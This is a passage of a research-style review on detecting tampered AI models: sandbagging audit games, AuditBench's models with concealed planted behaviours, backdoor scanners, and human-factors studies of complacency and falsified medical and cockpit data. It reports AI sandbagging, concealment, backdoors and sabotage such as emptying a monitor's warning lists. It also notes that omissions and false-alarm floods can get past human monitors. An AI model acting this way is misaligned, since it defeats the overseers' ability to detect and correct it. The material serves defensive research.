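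Yew shows how expectations can distort a comparison. It was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which the blue team already knew to be honest, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team therefore had an almost exact duplicate of Yew available throughout the game. But because the team expected a model of that size to do better, it still found Yew's behaviour suspicious, for instance when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. A long-term user who believes that the latest update made an assistant smarter could make the same mistake.

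AI tools for reading transcripts were no more reliable. One agent suggested that Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test might be deliberate because it was so close to 50%, but Baobab was an honest model.

Internal evidence was better, but the blue team relied mainly on its prompting experiments because it had no good way to tell which internal readings were reliable. Its probes, small classifiers designed to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. They also reacted to harmless double negatives in Baobab's answers, and one of Oak's probes failed for unexplained reasons.

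Training suspect models worked best. The blue team trained a suspect model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then checked whether the suspect's score on the whole test jumped. A large jump suggests that the model already had the ability. This method exposed Cedar and led the team to suspect Maple less. The team ran out of time to try it on the one task where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

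But honest models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science test, and so did the trusted reference model on another test. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use this kind of training to remove any hidden weakness before they test a model for dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. However, the training requires correct solutions, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

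People can recognise clumsier sandbagging. In a practice game with simpler models, the red team made only a token effort to win. By reading transcripts, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, which had made obviously intentional mistakes. It became moderately suspicious of the other after trying different prompts, and it raised no false alarms. In the main game, the blue team lost to a red team that had prepared for its methods.

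People who audit research code have similar trouble telling sabotage from honest mistakes. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, reviewers working with AI help were generally too suspicious, and they rated a sabotaged project as more suspect than an honest one only about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Sandbagging tests since the game

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tries to detect sandbagging from the pattern of a model's results. The pattern is unusual if a model fails questions that models of similar overall ability usually pass, even if its total score looks plausible. The researchers set the threshold so that the method wrongly flagged 10% of 171 genuine models. The figures below combine results from three ways of getting a model to underperform.

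| Kind of underperformance | Test runs flagged |
|---|---|
| On selected questions | 28 of 31 |
| When a trigger is present | 29 of 30 |
| Equally on everything | 11 of 31 |

A model that underperforms equally on everything is hard to catch because its results look like those of a weaker, honest model. Saved scores from an earlier version would help most in this case, because they would show the drop without special statistics.

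Auditors can also ask the model directly. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including some from the Institute's game. Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak, falsely answered yes to three of them. Llama 3.1 8B did so for six, and three models from other families did so for none. An auditor who did not know how an unaltered Llama answers such questions could easily mistake these replies for evidence of a planted fault. That knowledge matters a great deal, but an auditor can get it in a few minutes by asking a clean copy the same questions.

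### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Five models are too few to show which kinds of fault auditors tend to miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 altered models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit to it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, with any correct guess counting as success.

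The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only use ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, had the altered model continue them as plain text, and showed the agent the results. Tools that examined the models' internals were less effective. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group and 22% with the hardest.

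A regular user would be most likely to notice the behaviours that the agent found through conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues list flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, which appeared in nearly every answer. The agent often missed behaviours that depended on context, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

One of those models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this. The agent did much better with a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. In these messages, the supposed user said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead to test. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A user outside Anthropic would have no reason to claim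 to work there, and could talk to the model for years without seeing the difference.

The agent sometimes saw a behaviour but described it wrongly. One model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Summaries could also distract the agent from what it would have found alone. It identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts without summaries, but in only 37 with them. When it had summaries, it spent less time questioning the model and more time following up ideas from them. A human operator who reads forum complaints about an update before checking their own evidence runs a similar risk.

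Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure the false alarm rate. Allowing ten guesses was also generous, because in a real audit of a commercial model, a list of ten possible faults would not be very helpful if nine were wrong. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 was small even by the standards of the time, and a current model might well do better.

### What a scanner can find without a person

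Microsoft's backdoor scanner, described earlier, returns a ranked list of candidate triggers without needing an auditor to suggest what the trigger might be. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that had a backdoor for writing insecure code.

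Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that the false alarm rate is low, and it could be as high as 20%. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% false alarm rate would make most flags false. But a candidate trigger is much easier to check than a vague suspicion, because someone can put it into a few prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner is less suited to triggers that are topics instead of fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one of the scanner's assumptions, that a backdoored model will readily reproduce its poisoning data. The test model's backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, so a devoted fan might have set it off on the first day of use. When the researchers let the model generate 512 short texts with no prompt, only one related to the backdoor.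 They did not test the rest of the scanner. Their own method ranked the relevant text second out of 512, between two meaningless texts full of numbers, so a person would still have had to recognise which result was important.

Microsoft warns that the scanner may also miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which lets a model's owner recognise copies of it. Because such triggers are not necessarily malicious, when a scanner does find a working trigger, someone still has to find out who inserted it and why.

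### Why ordinary operators are in a weaker position

Auditors can raise p, q and n, the three quantities in the earlier formula for noticing a backdoor. They choose prompts likely to provoke trouble, read the model's reasoning as well as its replies, and use automated agents to hold thousands of conversations. Operators send whatever their work requires and usually check only whether the answer is useful.

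Auditors in a game also have much better reason to trust their suspicions than operators at work do. In the earlier example, where tampering was rare, fewer than 2% of the skilled operator's flags were correct. In a game where three of the five models are saboteurs, as in Anthropic's experiment, 96% of the same operator's flags would be correct. A high success rate in such a game therefore does not mean that an equally skilled operator's alarms would be reliable at work.

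Operators do have the advantage of seeing the model do real work. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. Its users would then be the first people able to see the sabotage. If a coding assistant openly sabotaged one request in 200, a developer who sent 50 requests a day would encounter it about every four days. The developer might well notice deleted files or a disabled monitor, but only after the damage was done.

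### How much the auditors owed to familiarity

Bowman's experience with earlier Claude models may have helped, but the experiment cannot show how much because nobody without that experience took part. Recognizing the strongest evidence did not require it, since any competent programmer who read the transcript could see that emptying a monitor's lists of warning signs does not repair the monitor. Experience of previous audits may have been more useful for deciding which transcripts to read in a two-hour session.

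Familiarity with Claude could even have misled the auditor. All five models, including the honest ones, misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. Someone who knew that version well and flagged every model that seemed different from it would have flagged all five, for a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. The extra misbehavior led the auditor to give the honest models some chance of being saboteurs, but the auditor kept it below 50% because there was no further evidence of clear sabotage.

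Treutlein and colleagues also point out that the saboteurs' average scores would have exposed them if the honest models had been as well behaved as the released one. Knowing the normal behaviour would then have been enough to catch them, but anyone could have learned it by looking up recorded scores. No published game seems to have given the same altered models both to people who had used the original for months and to people who had not.

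## How long experience with reliable automation affects monitoring

Operators mostly use a system to get other work done, and the longer it works well, the less reason they have to check it. Psychologists use the term automation complacency when people check an automated system less carefully because it has usually been right. The evidence comes mainly from simulated cockpits, baggage screening and hospitals. It suggests that long experience can make people less likely to look for a fault, even if it makes them better at recognising one.

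### Watching a system that is usually right

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. In some versions the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. In others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. An assistant with unpredictable lapses may therefore keep its users more alert than one that performs steadily.

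When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The signs of failure were evidently easy enough to see, but people with other work to do were not looking for them. An auditor with two hours to read transcripts is like the participants who only had to monitor, while a developer with a deadline is like those who had other tasks.

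Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied how monitoring changes as people gain experience with a system. The fullest account of the results is in Bailey's earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004). Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures, and in the second of two experiments they had to detect a single failure over three sessions. With highly reliable systems, their monitoring kept getting worse as they gained experience, and it was worst when the display was demanding to read. People who trusted automation more, and who said they used it more often, also monitored less well. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if regular use made people vigilant.

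Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's advice over other evidence. This bias can make people follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second operator who relies on the same assistant may therefore add less protection than the earlier calculation for independent flags suggests.

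Parasuraman and Manzey explain both effects mainly by attention. People with several things to do look where they expect trouble, and when failures are very rare, they have no reason to expect one in any particular place. This is often a sensible way to work. Suppose a developer needs five minutes to check a piece of code properly. If the assistant gets one piece in 20 wrong, the developer spends 100 minutes checking for each error found. If it gets one in 500 wrong, finding each error takes almost 42 hours, and few employers would pay for that. The developer will probably keep checking only the kinds of code that have caused trouble before.

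A long-term user has more interactions (n in the earlier formula) in which to notice a backdoor, but complacency lowers the chance of noticing it when it fires (q). If q fell from 50% to 10% after the first year, the user would need five more years to match the first year's chance of catching a rare backdoor.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even people who are actively searching miss more when there is seldom anything to find, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched artificial images of baggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the researchers reduced the share of bags containing one from 50% to 1%.

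Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens to specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, each with between 5 and 30 years of experience. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, knowing they were in a study.

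| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

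One likely reason for the difference is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something they believe to be rare. This would reduce both hits and false alarms without changing their underlying ability. By the earlier formula, the radiologists' d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With so few cancers, that gap could easily be due to chance. People may also search less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites evidence that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

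The effect is much stronger for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game where players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which could explain some of the gap. Users of AI systems similarly lack practice at recognising tampering.

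Some of these misses are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty answers they can correct if given the chance. Haste probably explains more of the errors in laboratory tasks, where people press a button hundreds of times, than in a clinic, where radiologists report on each case.

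Experts can also overlook something large when they are looking for something else. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to one scan, and only four of 24 radiologists reported it. Similarly, a developer who checks an assistant's code for bugs might not notice that the code also sends a file to an unfamiliar address. Wolfe adds that finding one target makes people less likely to report another in the same image. If the same is true of code, finding an ordinary mistake could make a developer less likely to notice a planted one nearby, and an attacker could add the ordinary mistake on purpose.

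### Doctors with faulty AI advice

Medical researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists classified a mammogram correctly.

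| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, yet they still misclassified more than half of those mammograms. The drop in each row may overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because correct advice may have raised the scores in the middle column, and nobody read the same mammograms without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had far more opportunities to become suspicious than they would have with a system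 that rarely failed.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment with a fault closer to tampering. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician diagnosed two cases alone, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a systematically biased one. About half also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of a chest X-ray the model had used.

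| Help received | Accuracy compared with working alone (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, which could be chance. They should have helped more, because they showed the fault directly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians saw only three cases from the biased model, mixed with three from the ordinary one. Someone who used the biased model for months might eventually notice that it often highlighted bones when it was supposed to assess lungs.

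Language models can mislead doctors in the same way, even doctors trained to use them critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on using and criticising AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. These averages cover all six cases, so the gap on the three with planted errors was probably about twice as large. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

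People may know that a system has influenced them without knowing whether it helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Their accuracy improved overall, but 26 students did worse with AI, while 65 did better. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed.

One trial of routine care showed less sign of the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught any.

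### False findings and missing ones

Experience protects people from some wrong advice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial AI software. In half the scans, the software marked at least one harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at these places in 19 of 30 judgements without the software, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false marks. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 judgements both with and without the software.

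The software in that study pointed the experts to a particular vessel, and they could see that it was normal. Readers get no such prompt when the software misses a real abnormality. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers said they were not very concerned about aneurysms the software might miss, because they assumed the manufacturer had designed it to miss very few. The most experienced readers also spent about a quarter less time on each scan with the software.

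*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Among the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Of the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared more with AI (39%) than without it (21%).

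Eye-tracking showed that readers searched slightly less on the missed cancers, making 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47. That is a small change for such a large loss of accuracy, so the readers may also have looked at some tumours and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists in a Dutch team's study spent more time on areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

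An attacker would probably mislead an expert more effectively by making an assistant leave something out than by making it add something false. A code reviewer who reads a false security warning can check the line in question and dismiss it. But if the assistant stops mentioning one kind of vulnerability, the reviewer has to find each instance unaided, and may have stopped looking for them years ago.

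In these studies, the experience that helped was with the medical task, not with the AI system. Taib and colleagues' readers knew mammograms very well but had had little exposure to AI, and the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had only just started using theirs. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who warned that once they are used to a system that performs well, "even experienced radiologists might overlook possible changes in the performance" after a software update. This is an expert's judgement, not an experimental result, but it fits what Bailey found with simulated flight.

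### When experts do sense that something is wrong

The case that experienced observers can notice problems is stronger when they look at the evidence themselves. In experiments by the psychologist Karla Evans and others, radiologists who saw a mammogram for only half a second could often tell that the patient had cancer, sometimes even from an image of the opposite breast. They were much worse at locating the abnormality. Like the nurses Kahneman and Klein describe, they could sense a problem before they could explain it.

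A long-term user might develop a feeling for an assistant's answers like the one radiologists have for abnormal images. But radiologists learn from thousands of images, including many that later tests have shown to contain cancer. Their feeling also depends on abnormal images sharing a feature that normal ones lack, and code with a planted flaw may have no such feature.

In experiments with automated decision aids, noticing a failure can abruptly make people less complacent, and it affects their trust more strongly than correct advice does. A user may therefore become much more careful after a tampered assistant makes one conspicuous mistake. But a mistake unrelated to tampering has the same effect, and the added care can fade as good results accumulate.

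*Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) reports that experienced airline pilots have developed their own strategies against complacency. Pilots are taught to cross-check routinely, however, and office workers who use chatbots usually have no equivalent training.

### What has improved detection

Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that one effective measure is to make monitoring someone's only task. An organisation could set aside an hour a week for a developer to do nothing but examine a sample of an assistant's work. Faults would still be just as rare, so this might do less to counter the prevalence effect.

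Researchers have struggled to remedy that effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only one helped people find rare targets. The researchers interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and told people whether their answers were right. This also increased false alarms, so some of the improvement may have come from people becoming more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one.

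In later laboratory studies, researchers scattered test targets through the search and gave feedback after each, which also reduced misses. But the benefit depended on how often people had been tested on that kind of target, and it carried over poorly to other kinds. If code review works the same way, planting SQL injection flaws in an assistant's output would mostly teach developers to look for SQL injection. Inserted tests may also be no better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

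Planted faults can also be used to measure how much people miss. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could audit their screening by routinely inserting cases with known answers. A software company could do the same to estimate q for its own staff. A precise estimate would take time, because if developers missed 15 of 50 planted faults, the true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The estimate would also apply only to faults like the planted ones.

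Changes to the display have had mixed results. Explanations made no clear difference in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib's team recommends that manufacturers adjust their systems to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false prompts more easily than they can make up for missing ones. The team also warns against adding too many prompts. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

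Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI system on a separate set of cases that represent its patients. These tests resemble the saved test questions described earlier. They do not rely on staff vigilance, so their results do not deteriorate as staff grow used to the system.

### Why planted faults are probably harder to notice

These experiments suggest a rough upper limit on how well busy operators would notice tampering, because most of the conditions were easier than those operators would face. The participants knew what a failure looked like, whether it was a tumour or a malfunction on a display. Nobody had chosen the faults to escape these particular people's notice, as a skilled attacker would. Wrong advice was also very common in the medical experiments, affecting half the recommendations that some of the Pakistani doctors received and 28 of the 60 cases in the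 British study.

A backdoor may activate far less often than anything these researchers tested. The trigger in the earlier example appeared in one request in 100,000, at least 100 times less often than many of the items that players in Mitroff and Biggs's game usually missed. Even if a developer noticed it 27% of the time, as the players did with their rarest items, the chance of catching it within a year would be about 3%.

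The limit is approximate because operators of AI systems can have some advantages. A clumsy attacker may leave signs much more obvious than a small tumour, and a developer can rerun a suspicious request or compare the answer with another model's. The flight-simulator participants also had hours of practice, while real operators have months, and nobody has measured whether months of use would deepen complacency or eventually teach people what to watch for.

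## Doctors, pilots and plant operators shown falsified information

Falsified information can be harder to notice than a rare tumour or a failing gauge, because the person falsifying it can choose a change that looks normal to an expert. In experiments, radiologists who had no warning missed nearly all such changes, while airline pilots usually realised within minutes that something was wrong. The difference probably has less to do with skill than with what other information they could check. The pilots could look out of the window or call air traffic control, but the radiologists had only the altered scan.

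### Scans with cancers added or removed

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds lung tumours to CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) or removes them. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans, spending about ten minutes on each. They did not know that the researchers had altered 60 of the scans.

Each of the three radiologists read 30 scans to which the researchers had added tumours, and together they diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings. Each also read 30 scans from which the researchers had removed every tumour, and together they found no cancer in 81 of the 90 readings. They were clearly good at reading unaltered scans, making only one mistake in 60 readings.

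None of the three radiologists suspected tampering. When asked whether anything had seemed abnormal, one mentioned noise in the image where a tumour had been, and the other two mentioned nothing. The consequences in a hospital could have been severe, because the radiologists agreed that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed follow-up. Radiologists with more experience judged the false tumours to be more dangerous.

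The researchers then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to find the changes in 20 more scans. After this warning, the share of added tumours that fooled the radiologists fell from 99% to 70%, while the share for removed tumours fell only from 96% to 90%. These figures come from the paper's main results. Its introduction gives the rates after the warning as 60% and 87%.

The radiologists were no better than chance at finding removals. Together they recognised two of 30 places where a tumour had been removed, and wrongly suspected a removal at five of 23 unaltered places. Removals give a suspicious reader less to examine than added tumours do, because they leave what looks like healthy tissue. The breast-screening readers in the previous section had the same difficulty with cancers that their AI tool failed to mark.

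A cruder forgery was much easier to detect. The researchers pasted tumours from other patients' scans into ten healthy scans and mixed these with ten genuine cancer scans. One of the radiologists caught all ten forgeries, which had visible faults such as airways that stopped abruptly, but also judged three of the genuine scans to be fake. After the warning, the same radiologist had noticed a recurring pattern in the better forgeries that revealed several of them. Experts can therefore learn to recognise an attacker's method once they know about the attack, at least until the method improves.

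A second opinion would not have helped much, because the three radiologists saw the same false evidence and so agreed closely. A prize-winning AI model for lung cancer screening did no better, and the added tumours fooled it every time.

### Whether experience helps people spot a forgery

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues altered mammograms to fool both a diagnostic AI model and the radiologists who might check its work. The altered images changed the model's answer in 69% of the cases it had judged correctly. Five breast imaging specialists then labelled each of 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. Next, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered copy and the difference between them. They then judged a new set of 440 images.

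| Reader's years in breast imaging | Altered images caught, before the examples | Altered images caught, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

In the first test, the reader with the most experience caught the fewest altered images, and the one who caught the most had half as many years of experience. Five readers are too few to estimate the effect of experience, but a large benefit would probably have been visible.

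The examples also had mixed effects. The reader with 12 years of experience improved, catching many more altered images while still accepting almost all the real ones. The reader with 13 years caught altered images 14 percentage points more often but accepted real ones 16 points less often. That reader's d′ was about 0.4 before and after, so the examples made them more suspicious but no better at telling altered images from real ones.

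Suspicion also led specialists to reject genuine images. In an earlier session, the same five specialists judged 100 images without being told that all were genuine, and three of them rejected at least 40% as fake. An organisation that tells its staff to watch for tampering could get a similarly large number of false reports.

Several more recent studies used images generated entirely by AI. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports an experiment led by Mickael Tordjman with 17 radiologists from six countries. They first rated the technical quality of X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. Once they all knew this, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. The two percentages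 measure different things, but they show that most of the radiologists could see signs of forgery that they had not thought to look for.

The radiologists diagnosed about 92% of cases correctly whether the image was real or fake, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. A radiologist who can diagnose an image easily has little reason to question where it came from, just as a developer has little reason to question an AI assistant whose code runs.

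In that study, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI made a difference. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports the same two results from a test of 182 radiologists by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025) also found that doctors who examine the bowel did not do better with experience.

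Specialist experience did help a little. In Cronshaw and Williams's test, radiologists who specialised in the relevant part of the body classified 80.7% of images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the others. In Tordjman's test, specialists in bones and muscles did significantly better than other radiologists. Specialisation is the closest thing in these studies to familiarity with one AI system, as opposed to general seniority. The results suggest a real benefit, but a difference of four percentage points would hardly change how far anyone should rely on such experience.

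The method of forgery mattered much more. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays of diseased patients and 1,280 synthetic ones. They recognised 56% of the synthetic images that an AI model had made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those it had made from a description and a real X-ray of a healthy person. An attacker who alters an existing AI model likewise keeps most of its normal behaviour, so users may find the altered model harder to detect than an imitation built from scratch.

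*Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two experienced neuroradiologists could barely tell synthetic brain scans from real ones. They labelled 19% of the synthetic scans and 17% of the real ones as synthetic.

The four readers in Wang and colleagues' study flagged 45% of the synthetic X-rays and 7.6% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. As in the earlier examples, most of their flags would be wrong in a hospital where synthetic X-rays were rare.

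Readers detected more synthetic X-rays when Wang and colleagues took ones that a reader had accepted as real and showed each beside the real X-ray it was meant to resemble. In a clinic, a radiologist can often compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues expect that these earlier images would expose a wholly invented one but that a small change to the patient's own scan would be harder to catch. None of these experiments tested radiologists who had followed the same patient for years.

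### Pilots with falsified instruments

Pilots train regularly for equipment failures and can check several cockpit instruments against each other. In *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator through three radio attacks. The captains had a median of 19 years in commercial flying. Each pilot first flew a normal flight to get used to the controls, and then all met the attacks in the same order.

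One attack set off a false alarm that the ground was dangerously close when the aircraft was about 500 feet up and coming in to land. Another made the collision-avoidance system report aircraft that did not exist and issue instructions to climb or descend. The third set off no alarm, but falsified the glide path, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, so that it led to a point about two kilometres past the correct one.

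| | False ground alarm | False aircraft | False glide path |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 20 of 30 abandoned the landing | 29 of 30 obeyed the orders while the system was fully on | 26 of 30 abandoned the landing |
| Later response to the system | 12 switched it off | 11 switched it off and 15 reduced it to warnings without orders | 25 of the 26 would not trust it on a second approach |
| Felt the attack made the flight less safe | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

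All 30 pilots noticed a problem with the glide path, including the four who landed anyway because they could see the runway and correct their height. But they noticed late, and those who abandoned the landing did so at about 930 feet on average, just over a minute before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed fine until the runway lights came into view. These lights show two red and two white when an aircraft is at the right height and turn all white when it is too high. They do not depend on the radio signal, so the attack did not affect them.

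Several pilots pointed out that the lights would have been little help in thick cloud. A false path that ended short of the runway would also have been much more dangerous, because the approach might have looked normal until very late. The high detection rate therefore depended partly on good weather and on which way the attackers moved the path.

The false aircraft took longer to recognise. On average, pilots followed 4.5 orders to climb or descend before they turned the system down. Most eventually decided the aircraft were not real, because the orders came far too often, the aircraft moved strangely, or air traffic control could not see them. Some pilots said they normally get at most one such order a year. Knowing the usual rate helped them, and it could also help a developer whose assistant suddenly starts refusing requests every hour.

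Even after recognising that the aircraft was false, the pilots had to choose between obeying orders they no longer believed and giving up some protection against a real collision. Six made further manoeuvres to avoid the false traffic. Two returned to their departure airport according to the paper's table of responses, or four according to its discussion. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate from Britain's aviation regulator that a diversion costs an airline between £10,000 and £80,000. Abandoning a landing and trying again costs far less, a little over $200 in fuel for a Boeing 737 at 2019 prices.

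An attacker might want the pilots to switch off the system, in which case their sensible response would complete the attack. Similarly, an attacker could cause constant false alarms in the software a company uses to monitor its AI agents. Staff might recognise the alarms as false and turn the software off, leaving the agents unwatched.

Noticing a problem was also much easier than identifying it. After the false glide path, eight pilots concluded that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the rest of the landing system. Eleven others could not identify the fault and switched to satellite navigation or radar guidance from the ground. Both responses were safe, because the pilots had alternatives that did not require a diagnosis.

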